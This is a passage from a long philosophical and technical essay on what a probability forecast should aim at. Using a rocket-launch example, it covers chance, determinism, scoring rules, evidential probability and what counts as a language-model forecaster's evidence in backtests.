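This is true of more than chance. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes an "expert" as someone who began with the same beliefs as you and has since seen more. If you learn her probability and nothing else, you should adopt it. Until then, your expectation of her probability must equal your own probability, so merely hearing that she exists shouldn't change the odds you offer. An engineer who has seen the test result is an expert in this sense, and so is a meteorologist who has seen only a better weather forecast. They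 will probably report different numbers, but the outsider's expectation of each is 0.62. Dawid calls chance a "universal expert" because everyone should defer to it, whatever their starting beliefs. That doesn't settle whether a forecaster should also try to estimate it.

### If everything is already settled

Lewis derives a second version of the principle, in which an event's chance equals the credence any reasonable person would have after learning the complete history of the world so far and how chances depend on history. So the chance is what a reasonable forecaster's credence would become after learning the hidden state. How far the chance is from 0.62 depends on how much the hidden state settles the outcome.

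If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the world at one time fixes everything that happens later. Someone who knew that state and the laws would give a rocket that had passed its test a probability of 1 or 0 instead of 0.9, and would be right every time. The split of the outsider's expected Brier score of 0.236 into irreducible and reducible parts therefore depends on which facts we count as settled.

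| Facts counted as settled | Chance of success | Irreducible part | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only | 0.62 | 0.236 | 0 |
| Public evidence and the test result | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Complete state of a deterministic world | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.236 |

A developer who wants a model to report "the chance given the hidden state" therefore has to specify which facts that state includes. If it includes every fact and the world is deterministic, the target probability is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

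Physics doesn't settle whether the world is deterministic. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, points out that textbook quantum mechanics includes a random process but that another version, Bohmian mechanics, makes the same standard predictions from deterministic laws. Even if the fundamental laws are random, everyday events may involve very little randomness. Lewis thought that a coin toss was a real chance process, partly because of the coin's collisions with air molecules. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, replies by citing a machine built by the statistician Persi Diaconis and colleagues, which controls a toss so finely that a coin placed in it heads up lands heads up.

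Can a deterministic world contain chances other than 0 and 1? Lewis's answer was "it can't be done". Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, defends that answer by arguing that only 0s and 1s could play the role of chance in such a world. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, who disagrees, sets out three arguments of Schaffer's:

- **Credence.** The complete history and the laws are admissible evidence. Anyone who had them would be certain whether the launch succeeds, so by the Principal Principle the chance must be 1 or 0.
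- **Possibility.** If failure has some chance, there should be a possible world with the same history and the same laws in which the launch fails. In a deterministic world that does succeed in launching the rocket, there is none.
- **Laws.** Chances should follow from the laws together with history, and deterministic laws yield only certainties.

Loewer argues for the other side from classical statistical mechanics, which combines deterministic laws with probabilities. The theory explains why ice melts in warm water by giving a minute probability to the arrangements of molecules that would make the ice grow. Loewer argues that this probability couldn't explain the melting if it only measured a physicist's ignorance, because a physicist's ignorance doesn't affect whether ice melts. He borrows another idea of Lewis's, that the laws of nature are the summary of the world's facts that best balances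 simplicity and information. Adding a probability distribution over the initial conditions of the universe makes the summary far more informative and only slightly less simple. Loewer concludes that the distribution belongs among the laws and that its probabilities are objective chances.

Schaffer objects that a summary listing the exact initial conditions would be even more informative, since with deterministic laws it would imply every later event. Glynn answers that such a list would not describe what happens in general kinds of situation, such as crossing two pea plants. It's also unclear how much the list would complicate the summary. Carl Hoefer, another defender of deterministic chance whom Glynn quotes, asks whether it would make the summary infinitely more complex or add just one proposition, and finds no answer in Lewis.

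Glynn proposes that chance depends on a level of description as well as on a time. When two crossed pea plants each carry one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow and one for green, Mendel's laws give a 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875 chance that the offspring has round, green peas. In a deterministic world, the laws governing its particles give a chance of 1 or 0. Glynn accepts both as chances at different levels, just as 42% and 26% were both chances, at different times, of escaping the labyrinth's bad turns before the deadline. The complete state of the particles is then inadmissible relative to the Mendelian chance, which blocks the argument from credence.

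In *Deterministic Chance*, Eagle (2011) reaches a similar conclusion from how people ordinarily use the word "can". An event has some chance only if it can happen, and what "can" happen depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. A man can speak Finnish given his larynx, but can't given his schooling. Eagle (2019) later raised a harder problem for deterministic chance in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*. He argues that an event has no chance of happening once it is settled that it won't, and that whether something is settled doesn't depend on who knows it. For example, a vote may already be over before people who arrive late at the meeting find out about it. He thinks defenders of deterministic chance can resist this argument, but they may have to give up more than they did to resist earlier ones.

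Gallow concedes that some of the dispute may be only about the word "chance". Schaffer can accept 0.9 as a well-informed epistemic probability, and Glynn agrees that the chance at the lowest level is 1 or 0. On either view, 0.9 is the right forecast in a deterministic world only relative to some description of the rocket, such as "passed its test", and a grader who uses 0.9 as a target has to state that description.

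### Why a spun wheel gives one half

The dispute is about more than a word, though. A casino can't excuse a loaded die by saying nobody knew it was loaded, as Gallow notes, because whether a die is fair depends on where its weight is. Probabilities in deterministic systems seem to depend partly on physical facts and partly on ignorance. The *method of arbitrary functions*, developed by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, shows how the two combine. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), Johannes von Kries had laid its foundations at least ten years earlier.

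Gallow works through a simplified roulette wheel. It has 36 pockets of 10 degrees each, alternately black and red, and a fixed pointer that begins at the start of a black pocket. The croupier spins the wheel at V degrees per second, and friction slows it at a constant rate δ. The wheel stops after V/δ seconds, having turned

V²/2δ degrees

Black wins if the total is between 0 and 10, between 20 and 30, and so on. The speed of the spin therefore determines the colour.

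Suppose friction slows the wheel by 20 degrees per second every second. A spin that starts at 360 degrees per second then turns the wheel 3,240 degrees, which is exactly nine turns. Speeds from 360 to about 360.56 give black, speeds from there to about 361.11 give red, and then it's black again. A change of 0.15% in the speed is enough to change the colour.

No croupier is that consistent, so suppose this one's speeds follow a bell curve centred on 360 with a standard deviation of 18. The black and red bands under the curve are so narrow that each has almost the same probability as its neighbours, and none has more than about 1.2%. Because the curve has a single peak, the small differences between neighbours mostly cancel, and the total for black is within about 0.6 percentage points of 50%. The same is true for a stronger croupier whose curve is centred on 450. Two spectators who disagree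 about the croupier's strength will therefore still agree that the probability of black is about one half. If the black pockets were twice as wide as the red ones, they would agree on about two thirds.

Once the wheel is moving, its final position is as settled as the rocket's test result. A spectator who had measured the speed could work out the colour, though the calculation might take longer than the spin. Anyone without that measurement should still report a probability of one half.

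Despite its name, the method of arbitrary functions does not work for every curve. A croupier who could always hit a speed between 360 and 360.5 would get black every time, and Diaconis's machine has roughly that much control over coin tosses. Mathematicians have dealt with this by taking limits. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) restates one of Poincaré's results in modern terms. If a wheel starts at angle Y and turns at a steady speed X, its angle after time t is tX + Y. As t grows, the probability spreads evenly around the circle, provided that X and Y have a joint probability density, which rules out speeds concentrated on exact values. Gallow doubts that such limits explain real wheels, because real spins are slow and a wheel would vaporise at close to the speed of light.

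The method therefore needs a reason to set aside the odd curves, and philosophers disagree about the reason. According to Gallow, Michael Strevens takes the curve from the actual or hypothetical frequencies of different speeds, while Loewer treats the initial distribution as a law of nature. Gallow, like Wayne Myrvold before him, takes the curve from reasonable people's credences about the speed. The probability of one half then depends partly on ignorance, because it starts from credences, and partly on physics, because the wheel's motion maps nearly all of those credences to the same answer.

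The rocket's test result doesn't wash out like this. If p is someone's credence that the rocket passed, their credence in a successful launch is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Someone who thinks a pass is 50% likely should say 0.55, and someone who thinks it is 70% likely should say 0.69, so a 20-point disagreement about the test leaves a 14-point disagreement between their forecasts. The 0.9 for a rocket that passed may be more like the wheel, if the remaining failures depend on tiny differences in wind and vibration, because informed people could then agree on it without measuring those differences. They would need evidence about the particular fact to agree on a sealed test result, an uncounted ballot or a committee's unannounced choice.

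### Which launches count as similar

The engineer's 0.9 would probably come from a record of earlier rockets that passed the same test. Some theories go further and define probability as the frequency in such a record. Lewis rejects that because a chance and a frequency can differ. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Imagining an endless series of tosses doesn't help much, since the series could go many ways and there is no fact about which way it would have gone.

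Frequency theories also face the *reference class problem*. This launch belongs to many groups, including rockets that passed the test, launches by this company and launches in winter, and each group may have a different success rate. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only 10 paid for. The crowd included 10 Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.99 based on the whole crowd, 0.1 based on the Scouts and 0.33 based on the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert see no basis for choosing among these.

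Their numbers are enough to determine whether Alfred paid. Nine of the ten people who paid were Scouts, so at most one of the two Canadians who paid was not a Scout. At least one Canadian Scout therefore paid, and Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there, so he paid. Each of the three frequencies was misleading on its own, and the answer came from using them together. If 20 people had paid, the same reasoning would have failed and the problem would remain.

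Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, compares the reference class problem to the problem of using one's total evidence. Intuitively, all the relevant evidence determines the right class, but it is hard to say which evidence is relevant without already having some probabilities. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek had argued that the problem affects frequency theories and any other account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. He argues that the metaphysical problem of which probability an event really has goes away if every probability is a probability *given* something. The launch then has one probability given a pass and another given the public evidence, and neither is the real one. The epistemological problem of which one to rely on remains.

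Dawid reaches a similar view of single events. A student named Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his record in other exams, from other students' results in statistics, or from his own repeated attempts at this exam. Given suitable assumptions, each frequency is an expert's number in Dawid's sense, and anyone who learned only that frequency should adopt it as their probability. But the three will typically differ because they rest on different information. Dawid also starts with probabilities for individual events and asks what they imply about frequencies in groups. This seems to give essentially one value for each event, but only relative to a specified body of information, and usually nobody can compute it.

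Disagreements between forecasters are easier to resolve when they answer many questions. Suppose two models use the same public records to forecast 10,000 launches, and on 2,000 of them one gives about 0.55 and the other about 0.70. Roth and Tolbert propose treating those 2,000 launches as a separate reference class. Their success rate can't be close to both numbers, so at least one model is wrong there and its developer can correct it. Two models therefore can't keep disagreeing substantially on a large share of cases while both fit the data. This method doesn't help with a single launch, which has no success rate to compare with the forecasts. It also can't supply information missing from the records. If neither model has seen any test results, both may give 0.62 for every launch and pass every check that their shared records allow.

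## Whether a forecast should aim at the chance or at the truth

Two models that give 0.62 for every launch may be using their records as well as possible. But 0.62 never matches the chance, which is 0.9 or 0.2 once the company has run the test, or the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Whether either mismatch is a fault depends on what a credence is supposed to match.

Someone who believes that the launch will succeed is right if it does. A credence of 0.9 can't be true or false in that way, so it needs another standard. Alan Hájek proposed in an unpublished paper, *A Puzzle about Degree of Belief*, that agreement with objective chance is to credence what truth is to belief. Cariani (2016), in *Chance, Credence and Circles*, describes this as the thesis that chances vindicate credences. The thesis fits how people talk about games. A gambler who is 50% sure that a fair coin will land heads seems to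 have got something exactly right, even after it lands tails.

By this standard, an engineer who says 0.9 about a rocket that passed its test is perfectly accurate even if the rocket explodes, while the outsider who says 0.62 is always somewhat inaccurate.

### Closeness to the truth

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) keeps truth as the standard for credences but makes accuracy a matter of degree. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. If the launch fails, a credence of 0.9 in success was inaccurate, whatever the chance of success was.

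A forecaster who aims at the truth can still report a probability between 0 and 1, even though only 0 and 1 can be perfectly accurate. Joyce explains why with a distinction that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey drew between guesses and estimates. Someone who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get in ten at-bats tries to name the exact number, so a guess of two is equally wrong if the player gets three or ten. An estimate only has to be close. It can be sensible to estimate 3.27 hits, although no player can get that number, because being slightly wrong for certain is better than risking a large error. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a number that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

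The distinction between a guess and an estimate also helps the outsider if the standard is chance. The chance is either 0.9 or 0.2, so 0.62 must be wrong as a guess, but it may still be a very good estimate.

Joyce's main result is that credences should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% confident that a claim is true and 20% confident that it is false has a Brier score, averaged over the two credences, of 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. Changing the credences to 70% and 30% improves the score in both cases, to 0.09 and 0.49. Joyce proves that any credences that break the laws of probability have an alternative that obeys them and is closer to the truth whatever happens, provided that the measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions.

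Calibration was also proposed as the standard, and Bas van Fraassen wrote that it plays the role that truth plays elsewhere. Joyce objects with an example in which someone has credences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in four claims, with strong evidence for the first two, and then learns that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to lower the last two credences almost to zero. But giving 0.5 to all four guarantees perfect calibration, so anyone who cared only about calibration would ignore the evidence for the first two.

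But Joyce's result doesn't favour 0.62 over 0.9. Someone who gives 90% to success and 10% to failure obeys the laws of probability, and no other pair of credences is closer to the truth whether the outcome is success or failure. Cariani describes a basketball fan, Steph, who is sure that Diana has a 40% chance of making a shot but is 90% confident that she will make it. Something is plainly wrong with Steph's credences, yet if Diana makes the shot, 0.9 was closer to the truth than 0.4.

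### Why Pettigrew changed his argument

Measuring distance from the chance helps explain what is wrong with Steph. In *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle*, Pettigrew (2012) replaced truth values with chances in Joyce's argument. He showed that if someone's credences violate the laws of probability or a version of the Principal Principle, which ties credence to expected chance, some other set of credences is closer to the chances in every possible case.

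The rocket shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that the rocket passed but still reports 0.9 for a successful launch. After the test, the chance that the rocket passed is 1 or 0, and the chance of a successful launch is 0.9 or 0.2. Adding up the squared distances for the two credences gives:

| Credence in a pass | Credence in success | Distance from the chances if passed | Distance from the chances if failed |
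|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.850 |
| 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.109 | 0.793 |

The second pair is closer to the chance whichever way the test went. It may not be closer to the truth, because a rocket that failed its test might still fly successfully, and then the first pair would be closer.

A forecaster with credence p in a pass can avoid being beaten like this only by reporting 0.2 + 0.7p for the launch, which is 0.62 if p is 0.6. But someone who is certain of a pass and reports 0.9 is also safe, so the argument requires the two credences to fit together but doesn't determine what p should be.

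Pettigrew later gave up this argument but kept its conclusion. Cariani explains that Pettigrew is committed to veritism, the view that accuracy about the truth is the only source of value in beliefs. Pettigrew thinks that, on almost any theory of chance, chances are "information-losing summaries of the truths". For example, a record of 100 launches can be summarised as a 90% success rate, but the summary leaves out which ten failed. Someone who cares only about the truth has no obvious reason to match the summary.

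Pettigrew's replacement account measures accuracy by distance from the truth and uses chances only to calculate expected accuracy. A set of credences is irrational if a rival set that meets certain conditions has higher expected accuracy under every chance function that might be the actual one. In the rocket example, using expected distance from the truth adds 0.09 to both distances in the pass column and 0.16 to both in the failure column. These additions come from the uncertainty left after the test and don't change which pair is more accurate. Pettigrew's change of mind therefore affects the reason for the forecast much more than the forecast itself. In *Précis and Replies to Briggs, Joyce, and Kotzen* (2018), Pettigrew still holds that someone who learns that a candidate's chance of winning is between 70% and 90% shouldn't be 98% confident of a win.

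Cariani doubts that the new argument would persuade anyone who didn't already defer to chance. By Steph's own credences, 0.9 has the best expected accuracy. To show that Steph is irrational, Pettigrew has to calculate each option's expected accuracy using the chances instead of Steph's credences, and Steph could reasonably ask why the chances should be used. Pettigrew concedes that his argument won't satisfy people who see no reason to defer to chance.

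### Different distances recommend different reports

The rocket calculation used squared distance, and that choice matters more than it might seem. With squared distance, 0.62 is the best report whether the target is the chance or the outcome. Now take the absolute distance from the chance. For a report q between 0.2 and 0.9, its expected value is

0.6(0.9 − q) + 0.4(q − 0.2) = 0.46 − 0.2q

The expected distance falls as q rises, so the best report is 0.9, which gives 0.28, compared with 0.336 for a report of 0.62.

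Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives different answers depending on its direction. Taken from the report q to the chance c, it is

q ln(q/c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c))

Its average is smallest when the log odds of the report equal the average log odds of the chances:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0.6 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.764

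This gives q ≈ 0.68. If we swap q and c in the formula, so that it runs from the chance to the report, the best report is again 0.62.

| Measure | Best report if the target is the chance | Best report if the target is the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Absolute distance | 0.9 | 1 |
| Divergence from target to report | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Divergence from report to target | about 0.68 | none, since the average is always infinite |
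| Exact matches only | 0.9 | 1 |

An instruction to aim at the chance is incomplete without a measure of distance from the chance. The two measures under which 0.62 is the best report both come from strictly proper scoring rules. For any such rule, the distance between a report q and a chance c is the extra loss a forecaster should expect from reporting q instead of c when the chance is c. This is the squared distance for the Brier score, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the chance to the report for log loss. A forecaster's expected score on the outcome is the average distance from the chance plus an amount that the report can't change. The same report minimises both, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between aiming at the chance and aiming at the truth.

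With these measures, the forecaster also doesn't have to decide whether determinism is true. If the complete state of the world already settles the launch, the chance is 1 or 0, but a report of 0.62 still minimizes the expected squared distance. With absolute distance, the best report would move from 0.9 to 1, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the rocket.

The problem can arise in practice because developers sometimes know the chances, or nearly know them. They can replay a saved game many times, or write a simulation with known probabilities. If they then grade a model by its average absolute error from those probabilities, they reward it for reporting the chance that would hold in the likelier hidden state. The model's best report would jump from 0.2 to 0.9 as its credence in a pass rose from 49% to 51%. Over many launches, a forecaster who always said 0.9 would score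 well even though only 62% of the launches succeeded.

### What the evidence supports

Neither chance nor truth explains why the outsider should be 60% confident that the rocket passed. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 for a further kind of probability, *evidential probability*, which measures how well a body of evidence supports a claim. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, defend the idea with an example much like the rocket. A fair coin toss decides whether the next toss will use a two-headed or a two-tailed coin. After the first toss, the objective probability that the second lands heads is 1 or 0, and people might have any degree of belief about it. But for someone who knows only the setup, the evidential probability is 1/2.

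Evidential probability applies even where chance has no obvious role. Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss Fred, who has a credence of 1/2 in Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, though he knows its objective probability is 1 or 0. They also imagine a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who has taken a drug that interferes with interpreting them. They suggest that the drug is part of the meteorologist's total evidence, so 1/2 may be the correct forecast. Evidence about how reliably a forecaster interprets data can therefore change what the forecaster should report.

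The weak point is that there is no agreed way to calculate these probabilities. Williamson thinks they can't be defined in more basic terms, while others have tried to show that they can. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that the evidence may not fix a precise probability for some claims, such as the claim that it will rain in Paris exactly 100 years from now. In the rocket example the 60% is given, but in a real forecast two careful people might read the same records and arrive at 55% and 65%. A grader can't look up which figure is right and has to wait for outcomes.

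Evidential probability is a poor standard for scoring forecasts, but it can still be the right thing to report. Joyce separates accuracy, which depends only on the credences and the truth, from other virtues such as being well justified. If the launch succeeds, a lucky forecast of 0.9 was more accurate than one of 0.62 but less justified. Under Joyce's norm, a person should hold the credences that are likely to be most accurate "in her best judgment". An outsider's best judgment comes from the evidence, so an outsider who wants to be close to the truth should report the evidential probability.

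Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that people should assess any claim about probability by their own current evidence, even if someone else made the claim with less. On this view, once the engineer has seen a pass, they should reject the outsider's claim that the launch is 62% likely to succeed. That explains how the two can really disagree. But the outsider was still rational to make the claim, so a grader shouldn't mark it down as false.

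### The trapped miners

Ethics has a well-known version of this problem. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, describes ten miners trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, with the evidence split evenly between the shafts. Closing the first of three floodgates saves all ten if they are in shaft A and kills them all if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are.

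Given our evidence, we ought to close the third gate, because it saves nine miners while each of the others saves five on average. If we knew where the miners were, we would save all ten. Parfit therefore says that closing the third gate is subjectively right, meaning right given what we have reason to believe, but certain to be objectively wrong. He uses the case to reject the idea that we should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. That rule would have us close one of the other gates, since each has a 50% chance of being the best choice and the third has none. Similarly, a forecast of 0.62 cannot match the chance of a successful launch, while a forecast of 0.9 has a 60% chance of matching it.

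The third gate is right because of how bad each mistake would be. If it saved only four miners, we should gamble on one of the others. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) makes a similar point with a driver at a blind country junction. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably best given all the facts, but the driver still shouldn't do it. If the only danger were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine. For a forecaster, the measure of error determines how bad each mistake is. If the measure is squared distance from the chance, a report of 0.9 has an error of 0 if the rocket passed and 0.49 if it failed, while a report of 0.62 has an error of about 0.08 or 0.18. The expected error is 0.196 for the report of 0.9 and 0.118 for the report of 0.62.

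Kolodny and MacFarlane are mainly interested in a puzzle about reasoning. Their version uses sandbags instead of gates. Blocking one shaft sends all the water into the other, and if we block neither, one miner drowns. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and if they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block A or we ought to block B, but clearly we should block neither. The same puzzle arises for the rocket. If it passed, the probability of success is 0.9, and if it failed, 0.2. It either passed or failed, so it seems to follow that the probability must be 0.9 or 0.2, and that 0.62 must be a mistake.

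Kolodny and MacFarlane solve the problem by rejecting modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", for conditionals like these. That is a drastic solution, and many philosophers prefer to distinguish two senses of "ought". Either way, the rocket argument is certainly bad. Buchanan and Dogramaci give a simpler example of the same mistake. A man has two children, at least one of them a girl. If the older is a girl, the probability that both are girls is 1/2, and the same is true if the younger is a girl. Reasoning by cases therefore gives 1/2, but the correct answer is 1/3.

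The outsider knows that the chance is some number other than 0.62, but it doesn't follow that the outsider objectively ought to report a different number, even if what we objectively ought to do can be irrational to try. A blog post, *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), answers the matching claim about the miners, that we objectively ought to block a shaft. Blocking the wrong one would kill everyone, so we can't know that we ought to block a shaft, described only in that way. Reporting a number other than 0.62 is no better as advice, because the outsider might follow it by saying 0.2 about a rocket that passed.

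An adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A might tell us, "No, you ought to block A." Kolodny and MacFarlane think this adviser is disagreeing with us, which is hard to explain if we were only talking about our own evidence. They add a second adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows more about how the water will flow, and whose best advice differs from everyone else's. This adviser doesn't fit a simple contrast between what the evidence supports and what all the facts support. Forecasting has the same in-between cases. A technician who heard the engines run for the full test and is 80% sure of a pass should report 0.76, while the outsider should report 0.62 and the engineer 0.9.

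If the rocket passed, we can say in hindsight that 0.9 would have been the best of these reports, but that doesn't mean the outsider should have made it. Parfit holds that blame should depend on subjective wrongness. Likewise, a grader who wants to measure the outsider's skill should judge the report by how well it fitted the outsider's evidence.

### When to adopt someone else's number

Dawid's expert, who began with your beliefs and has since seen more, is one case of a wider idea that the philosopher Haim Gaifman defined in 1988. We treat a source as an expert about an event A if

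credence in A, given that the source's probability for A is x, = x

Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) distinguishes experts who have more information from experts who are better at judging what the information supports. The engineer has more information. A veteran forecaster who has read only the public records could be the second kind of expert, and may be worth deferring to about what those records support, despite knowing nothing extra about the rocket.

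A forecaster can also defer to chance as an expert, but usually only if they know nothing else relevant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*. Under Pettigrew's preferred principle, as Cariani states it, a forecaster who does know more defers to the chance *given* their evidence. Before the test, the chance of success was 0.62, but the chance of success given a pass was already 0.9. Even an old chance is therefore a good guide if the forecaster conditions it on what has happened since. Levinstein's *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (2023) argues from closeness to the truth for a different form of deference, which also works if the chances are "modest", meaning that they leave some doubt about whether they are the true chances.

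A forecaster's future self is an expert only if it will remember today's evidence and reason properly about whatever it learns, so the meteorologist who expects to take the drug shouldn't defer to tomorrow's forecast. Without such problems, today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the forecaster might make later, weighted by their probability. The outsider's 0.62 is such an average if the company will publish the test result tomorrow. An outsider who expected tomorrow's forecast to average 0.7 would already have a reason to raise today's.

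A forecaster can treat a market price as an expert only if the traders know at least as much as the forecaster about the relevant facts and the price reflects their probability. If the launch contract trades at 0.80 and the outsider has only the public evidence, moving toward 0.80 may be sensible. An engineer who knows that the rocket failed its test should still report 0.20.

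## What counts as the forecaster's evidence

The outsider and the engineer can both be right about the rocket because they have seen different things. Two language models can both be right for the same reason, but it is harder to say what a language model has seen. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define an information set as everything available before the time of the forecast, and accept a forecast only if it depends on nothing outside that set.

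For a model that can search, *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) divides this information into what the model learned from its training data, which ends at its knowledge cut-off, and what it can retrieve up to the forecast date. The wording of the question can also add information, and the time allowed for reasoning limits how much the model can infer from all of it. "The credence given the evidence" is a definite number only once someone has fixed each of these.

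### Memory, search and wording

A model's weights store past events imperfectly. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, describe a model that correctly recalls Anna Sawai winning an Emmy but dates the ceremony a week late. They graded four leading models' memories of 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024. For each forecast, they then checked how well the model remembered the ten most similar past questions.

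Forecasts were worst where the model had remembered the wrong outcome. When one of the ten memories was wrong rather than partly correct, the forecast's loss was about 0.02 higher. When that memory was missing instead, the loss was only about 0.007 higher. The study is observational, so thin training data on a subject might cause both the bad memories and the bad forecasts. For markets that were still open, distance from the market price also had to stand in for error. Still, it makes sense that a false memory would do more harm than a gap, since the model may treat it as evidence.

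Retrieved documents are easier to inspect. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast the same events at several successive dates, with and without tools for searching dated news. The tools improved the Brier score of all 12. With them, the average score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while without them it stayed flat. (Most of these events have more than two possible outcomes, so the scores are higher than for yes-or-no questions.) The models' weights were the same throughout, so the improvement over time came from what they could read. Ye and colleagues kept market prices out of the prompt, but a price would also count as evidence for a model that could see it.

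The question itself is evidence because someone chose to ask it. A question about where a rapper will appear in court on a terror charge reveals that there is a charge. The forecaster can fairly use this information if the question was written in the same week as the forecast. It isn't fair to use it if the question was written after the event, because Ma and colleagues warn that the text, or even the order of the options, may then reveal the outcome.

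Longer reasoning adds no facts about the rocket, but it can change the forecast. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions. One search-based system got markedly worse at low reasoning effort, while another that broke each question down in a fixed way declined less. Ma and colleagues found no consistent effect across models. On their 100-point test, high effort raised GPT-5.4's score by 6.3 points over the default. Switching reasoning on raised Kimi K2.5's score by 0.3 points and lowered Qwen 3.5 Plus's by 1.7, but either change could be noise. Effort may also affect how much a model searches, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

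### Facts that only need working out

Mathematics provides purer cases, in which nothing is random. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The definition of pi settles the digit, but someone who hasn't calculated it should still say about 10%. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, use the term *logical uncertainty* for doubt about statements whose truth the reasoner hasn't calculated.

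Standard probability theory doesn't allow the 10%. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that a coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to everything provable from the axioms, which for arithmetic includes the output of any computation that finishes. Such a reasoner would therefore already be certain of the digit. Joyce's argument from accuracy leads to the same conclusion. If the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible case, so a credence of 100% is closer to the truth than 10% in all of them. But a reasoner who hasn't done the calculation can't tell whether the better credence is 100% or 0%. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that a realistic theory of personal probability has to allow for people who haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know.

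Scoring rules give a practical reason to allow for a forecaster's computational limits. Suppose someone asks whether each of many distant digits of pi is a 7, and a tenth of them are. A forecaster who says 10% each time has an average Brier score of 0.09. One who says 0% each time scores 0.10 and has an infinite log loss as soon as a 7 turns up. Only a forecaster who can calculate the digits will score 0.

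*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaces coherence with a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may trade. Roughly, the reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from those prices while taking only limited risk.

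Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20% for one distant digit after another. A simple trader could sell every time, and its profits would grow without limit because only a tenth of the digits are 7s. The prices therefore have to settle near 10%. If a fast program could find a pattern in the digits, the prices would eventually have to reflect that pattern instead. "Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets this standard, but its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't determine the right probability for a particular digit at a particular time.

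Ordinary forecasts can involve the same kind of uncertainty. Suppose the rocket company publishes the raw sensor readings from its test, and an engineer would need a week to work out from them whether the rocket passed. A model with one minute to answer may still do best to say 0.62. With enough time, it would reach 0.9 or 0.2 from the same readings. Anyone who asks what credence the evidence supports should therefore also say how much computation the forecaster gets.

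### When the answer is already known

In a backtest, a developer asks a model about past events and tries to limit it to what people could have known at an earlier date. Suppose the rocket failed in March, and in December the developer wants the forecast that a model would have made in February. A careful reader in February should have put the probability of success at 0.62, but a model that remembers the news from March has good reason to put it near 0.

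The developer wants the February probability, 0.62, but the December probability, 0.02, gets a better Brier score (0.0004 versus 0.384, where lower is better). To give the February number, the model would have to report what somebody else should have believed then instead of its own credence. *ExAnte* (2025) uses the term *ex-ante inference* for the skill of answering only from information available at a given date.

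A backtest can still include questions about hidden facts. Ma and colleagues allow questions about an outcome that was settled but not yet public on the forecast date, so the rocket's test result would be a fair question until the company published it. They treat one of their own questions, about a race in Monaco, as a violation because a report of the race was dated on the last day that the models could search.

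Leakage can start with the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that includes a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the answer couldn't yet be "yes". A model that knows the test date can deduce "no" without knowing anything about her health. In December 2026 a model couldn't deduce the answer from the date, because her hundredth birthday would have passed.

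Questions with distant deadlines can leak in the opposite direction. One earlier dataset contained questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this reason.

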